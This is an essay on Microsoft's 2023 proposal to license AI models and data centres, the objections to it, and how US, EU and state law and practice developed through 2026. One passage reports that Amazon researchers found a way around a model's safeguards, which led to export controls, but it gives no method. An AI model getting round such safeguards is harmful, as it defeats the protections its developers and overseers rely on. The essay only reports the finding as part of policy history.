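The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan thought that no government could enforce a licence for AI models. In AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they argued that malicious developers would train models without one. A government could search for these developers by monitoring data centres, but the monitoring would have to become more and more intrusive as training became cheaper.

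Their evidence was the cost of training models. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier to the same standard became 44 times cheaper. If language models followed that trend, one that cost $100 million to train would cost about $11.5 million four years later. They also estimated that anyone could train a model like Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, for less than $1 million. That estimate uses the lowest chip rental price they gave. The highest gives about $2.3 million, but a great many organisations could afford either sum. They concluded that licensing would buy "a few years of time" at most.

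A delay of a few years could still be valuable, because people understand the newest models least and would have time to prepare before many others could build the same thing. The argument from cost is very strong against a plan to keep an ability out of the wrong hands permanently, but weaker against a licence whose threshold moves with the frontier, which is closer to what Microsoft had in mind.

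Developers might also avoid licensed data centres. Kahn reported that a start-up called Together had proposed training large models on networks of unused computers, including people's laptops. Dally told the Senate that no country or company controlled a "choke point" in AI development, because developers abroad could get chips elsewhere. Nvidia had a commercial interest in saying so, since it sold the chips. Microsoft's case for data centre licences would fail if developers could do without the huge, specialised facilities that the most capable models needed in 2023.

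According to TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that stopping unlicensed developers would require "Orwellian" surveillance, and he doubted that China would follow the same rules. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University who wanted tougher AI laws than Microsoft did, also worried about surveillance.

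Smith told the Senate that banks had checked their customers for 30 years, imperfectly but with good results. He expected like-minded governments to agree on rules first. He also suggested linking licences to export controls, so that Nvidia could send chips to a country that worried the US government if the chips went to a trusted, licensed data centre that checked its customers. But he explicitly excluded China from that example, so he left Thierer's point about China largely unanswered.

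Americans for Prosperity also raised a political objection. Its *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* called licensing "a backhanded attempt to license speech" and asked whether a conservative search engine would get a licence for its chatbot. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), however, concludes that the First Amendment may give models or their outputs some protection but does not rule out regulation, although the government would have to define clearly when developers acquire a legal interest in their models. Precise criteria would also ease the political worry by giving officials less room to favour opinions they liked.

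### Objections to Microsoft's version

A legislature could meet some of the other objections by changing the scheme. Openly downloadable models are the hardest case. Anyone can download one and use it for almost any purpose, so its developer probably couldn't meet the know-your-customer rule, as Kahn pointed out. If the start-up in the example published its model's weights, the bank could run the model on its own computers without the start-up knowing.

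Smith answered by comparing the model licence to a driving licence. He told the Senate that nobody should be able to release a powerful model without passing "through that gate", just as nobody may drive without a licence. This explains why the developer of an open model might need permission, but not how it could keep track of users afterwards. A strict customer check would in effect ban the open release of highly capable models. Lawmakers could instead put the duty on the data centres that run them. Smith said Microsoft was trying to build safety controls into its data centres for this purpose, but those controls could not affect a model on somebody's private computer. His written testimony listed the effect on open models among the issues Congress still had to consider.

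Many critics feared regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. CyberScoop reported at the launch that some critics thought licences could hurt start-ups. Kapoor and Narayanan added that dependence on a few models is itself dangerous. A security flaw in one model could affect thousands of applications, and a job applicant the model rejected once might be rejected everywhere.

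The critics' claim that licences would concentrate the market is hard to reconcile with their claim that nobody could enforce a licence, since a rule that everyone ignored would not concentrate the market. Both could be true in the worst case, where law-abiding start-ups obeyed the rule and criminals did not.

Smith told GeekWire after the hearing that a system open only to a small number of companies would be "a huge step backwards", and that governments, not companies, would write the rules. But Microsoft had promised to help governments define the threshold, set the licence requirements and enforce them. Smith's preference for commercial aviation over nuclear weapons as a model for AI regulation did not help his case either. Kahn (2023), who reported it in *The atom bomb or the airliner?*, noted that few firms can meet aviation's standards. Unlike the blueprint, the Blumenthal-Hawley framework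 at least proposed strict conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff.

Microsoft also sold the kind of computing that the licence would make compulsory. It replied that developers could choose among several licensed operators or qualify to run their own data centres. That is a fair answer for a company like Google, but most start-ups would have to rent from a licensed operator. A cloud company would also be monitoring, and perhaps reporting, the training runs of developers that competed with its own AI products, a further conflict of interest that Microsoft did not discuss.

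The proposal for a new agency drew separate criticism from Stanford HAI, which warned that an AI "super-regulator" could duplicate or contradict the work of the many agencies that already had authority over AI. It pointed instead to incident reports and outside audits under government oversight, which would let officials check companies' claims without drastically expanding their own capacity. Smith agreed that one agency could not do everything and wanted the Food and Drug Administration to keep approving drugs. The blueprint would create less overlap than the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, whose regulator would also license models for high-risk uses.

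Some critics thought the licence would do too little. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* called licensing "especially insufficient" if it covered only the most capable models. Smith had conceded that licensing could not address every issue, and the blueprint relied on existing law for the rest. Hartzog doubted that procedures would be enough at any layer. He told the Senate that companies turn audits, assessments and certifications into box-checking exercises, and he wanted liability for badly designed systems and bans on some uses, such as emotion recognition. Microsoft's licence consisted largely of such procedures and would not have prohibited any use of AI outright.

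## How far law and government practice followed

Neither the United States nor the European Union has adopted the licences that Microsoft proposed. They and several American states instead required the largest developers to report on their models or publish safety information, so companies still decide whether to release a model. American practice came closest to such licensing in June 2026, when officials used export law to take two models off the market.

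The close resemblance between some of these rules and the blueprint is weak evidence that Microsoft influenced them, because Altman and others were proposing similar rules in 2023. China's regulator published its own draft rules that April, six weeks before Microsoft's report. Since August 2023, China has required providers of public generative AI services that could sway public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the state, which in practice works as a permit.

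### Reports in place of licences

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection of the model's weights and their red teaming results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

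These reports covered one step of Microsoft's model licence, the notice of a large training run. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10²³ calculations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. This partly solved Smith's problem of a small model that could help somebody create a virus, but only if the developer had used that kind of data. Officials could not refuse permission, so the start-up in the earlier example would have filed its reports and released its model as planned.

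Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly but had not finished it.

The EU's AI Act has lasted longer than Biden's executive order. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the order's main threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, which would exceed the European threshold but not the American one. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities. This is close to Microsoft's idea of starting with compute and adding capabilities later.

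A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it, which can happen before training ends. It must then test the model, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the 2026 amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not these duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a model off the market. This makes the EU's rules the strongest of those discussed here, but a developer still does not need the Commission's approval to release a model.

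California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. All covered developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. A start-up with little revenue would be exempt from most of these requirements even if its model were as capable as OpenAI's. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

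New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires permission to release a model. Both could face a federal challenge. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that an earlier Trump order set up a Justice Department task force on state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to win in court.

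In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill in Congress that came closer to requiring a licence than any of these laws. The bill, which has not become law, would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme.

### Washington's improvised controls in 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) required agencies to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help the government choose those partners.

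The order describes this framework as voluntary. It also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, although Congress could still create a licence. According to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), Trump had been due to sign a broader version on 21 May but delayed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other industry leaders.

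The review builds on earlier practice. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had voluntary agreements to test major developers' models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release. Taft suggests that participation in the new framework may become an industry norm, which could make it hard for a developer to refuse.

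Ten days later the Commerce Department went much further, sending Anthropic a letter demanding that it get an individual export licence before sharing its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with any foreign national anywhere. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies. Export law can treat giving a foreigner access inside the United States as an export, so the demand also covered foreign users there. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, including Americans (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

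The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to an Anthropic statement summarised by MLex (2026). Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the Commerce Department often sends such private letters about chips for China, but called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

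On 30 June Commerce withdrew the requirement, ending what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called an 18-day standoff. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 gradually, while the government at first cleared Mythos 5 only for American organisations.

Officials also pressed OpenAI to delay the public launch of its GPT-5.6 models and limit early access to partners the government had vetted. OpenAI scheduled the public launch for 9 July. *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics likened the policy to a licensing regime without legislation or clear rules. The two companies went through different processes within weeks of each other, and the government had published no standard for either.

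The comparison is fair in terms of effect, since for 18 days Anthropic needed a government licence to serve its foreign users. But Microsoft had wanted an agency to test models before release under known conditions, whereas Commerce intervened after release and by private letter. Some legal experts doubted that this use of its power would survive a court challenge. A developer could not have prepared for the decision, and the public could not judge whether it was consistent.

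In September the White House again asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models. On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on "super intelligence", a term Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use for AI. Microsoft was not among the six companies. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an independent auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding, but that it created no regulatory requirements.

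### Data centres, cloud customers and labels

Export controls came closest to the data centre licence that the blueprint proposed. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which limited the export of advanced chips to most countries. Cloud companies could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres abroad without a separate licence for each chip shipment. To qualify, they had to meet security standards and keep most of their AI computing power in the United States and closely allied countries.

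These authorisations resembled the licence Microsoft proposed in that they tied computing power to security standards. But they concerned where chips went, so a data centre in Iowa would not have needed one. They also came with limits that hurt Microsoft's sales, and in February 2025 Smith publicly opposed the caps on countries such as Poland and India. In May, just before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted by Just Security.

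The "know your customer" idea did not get past the proposal stage. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who used their service to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. This was narrower than Microsoft's version, which covered sensitive uses by any customer. It put the duty on the cloud company, while Microsoft had left open who should bear it. The rule was still a draft when Trump revoked the order behind its AI reporting duty. The identity checks had a separate basis in an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so a later administration could revive them more easily.

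Labelling has had more success, perhaps because it does not delay a model's release. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text in a way that software can detect, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is AI-generated. These duties began to apply in August 2026, with a short grace period for marking the output of systems already on the market.

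California's AI Transparency Act took effect the same month. It requires providers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden mark in the output, offer users a visible one and supply a free detection tool. From 2027, large online platforms will have to show users the origin data attached to a file. This helps with a weakness of Microsoft's service, whose signed records are of little use if the site that displays an image hides them.

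### Purchasing, research computing and partnerships

Microsoft's first point depended on the government's buying power, which the government used to promote other standards. In 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to apply minimum safeguards to AI that affected people's rights or safety, and to include suitable terms in contracts. The Trump administration replaced these instructions in April 2025 with its own for "high-impact" AI. Neither version required suppliers to attest that they followed the NIST framework. In July 2025 Trump also ordered agencies to buy only language models that met principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. This order works much as Microsoft proposed, but a supplier could satisfy it without reducing most of the risks in NIST's framework.

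The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published the same month, promised further changes to purchasing guidelines. It also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. States have given the framework more legal weight. A Texas law in force since January 2026, for example, gives companies a defence if they substantially comply with NIST's guidance.

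Academic researchers got part of what Microsoft had proposed. The National Science Foundation began piloting the National AI Research Resource in January 2024 with other agencies and private partners, and Microsoft contributed $20 million in Azure credits. In 2025 the foundation began looking for an organisation to run a permanent operations centre. Congress had not passed a law to establish the resource, so its future depended on annual budgets and donations. The donations also leave researchers partly reliant on the companies they may want to study.

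Microsoft has published its promised transparency report every year since 2024. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes the company's response to incidents and its work on evaluation with government institutes. The EU's planned database of high-risk systems roughly matches the proposed public registry, but it depends on the postponed high-risk rules.

The fifth point was so broad that almost any partnership would satisfy it. In July 2023 Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI formed the Frontier Model Forum to share safety practices. In February 2024 Microsoft and other technology companies promised to work against deceptive AI content in elections. Microsoft's list of posts, *Responsible AI*, includes evaluation work with the American and British institutes in May 2026. All of this is voluntary, and Microsoft was doing similar work before the blueprint.

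| Proposal | Nearest later rule or practice | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST-based purchasing | US budget office instructions on AI | Binding on agencies | 2025 version replaced 2024 version; no NIST attestation |
| Safety brakes | EU human oversight rule | Binding law | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Model licence | Biden's reporting order | Binding reports; no permission | Revoked January 2025 |
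| Model licence | EU duties for the largest models | Binding law; no prior approval | In force |
| Model licence | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Binding disclosure | SB 53 in force; RAISE starts January 2027 |
| Model licence | June 2026 review framework | Voluntary | Created by a standing order |
| Model licence | Export licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding on Anthropic | Withdrawn 30 June 2026 |
| Data centre licence | Authorisations in the diffusion rule | Binding export rule | Abandoned May 2025 |
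| Know your customer | US rule on foreign cloud customers | Proposal only | Not final when Biden's order fell |
| Know your content | EU and California labelling laws | Binding law | In force since August 2026 |
| Public registry | EU database of high-risk systems | Binding law | Waiting for the high-risk rules |
| Research computing | National AI Research Resource | Publicly funded programme | Pilot began January 2024; no founding law when operator search began |
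| Annual transparency report | Microsoft's own reports | Voluntary | Continuing |
| Partnerships | Frontier Model Forum and others | Voluntary | Continuing |

### Microsoft's own position, 2023 to 2026

Microsoft at first extended its call for licensing to the whole world. In a paper for the British government's AI safety summit, Microsoft (2023) supported a "globally coordinated licensing regime" for developing and deploying highly capable frontier models. It wanted licence holders and regulators to share their evaluation results with each other. The paper also described a private form of review by the joint Deployment Safety Board, which examined models, including GPT-4, before their release. Microsoft and OpenAI had run the board since 2021, and no outsider could appeal to it or overrule it.

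Microsoft's emphasis had changed by 1 November 2024, when Smith and Nadella issued a joint statement with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had opposed strict AI rules. They wanted regulation to focus on the application and misuse of AI, and to go ahead only if its benefits outweighed its costs, including those to start-ups. Their position is hard to reconcile with licensing models before anyone has applied or misused them. The statement appeared four days before the presidential election, so Trump's victory cannot have prompted it.

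When Smith testified to the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025, he asked for faster permits for electricity infrastructure, more skilled workers and wider exports of American AI, but no longer for licences. In February 2026 he told a summit in India that AI companies did not need laws to do the right thing in areas such as child safety, according to Hersey (2026), in *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*. In 2023 he had answered Hawley on the same subject by proposing a licensing obligation.

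Smith returned to the subject of regulation after the export controls. In July 2026 he complained to Nolan of "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and said that businesses could not plan without rules. He thought the government had been right to act on Fable 5 and that frontier models needed assessment before release. But he thought an export control was the only tool the government had. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to object. Smith said that foreign customers would not buy American services unless they could count on a continuous supply, and the shutdown had given them reason to doubt that they could.

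By October, Brad Smith was more specific. He told reporters in Dublin that industry and governments must "act with urgency" (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Besides discussing the emergency brake and incident reports, he asked whether government evaluators should sign off frontier models before release, and called this the most important measure. He thought voluntary pledges such as the September accord were a good step but no longer enough (Constantin, *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*, 2026).

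Smith now talks about inspection and certification instead of licences. If releasing a model without certification were illegal, the two approaches would differ mostly in name. He still uses aircraft certification as his example. But his three measures do not include a licence for data centres or a new American agency. He wants Britain to lead because he considers its AI Security Institute the best in the world at testing models. The institute would probably need new legal powers before it could stop a release.
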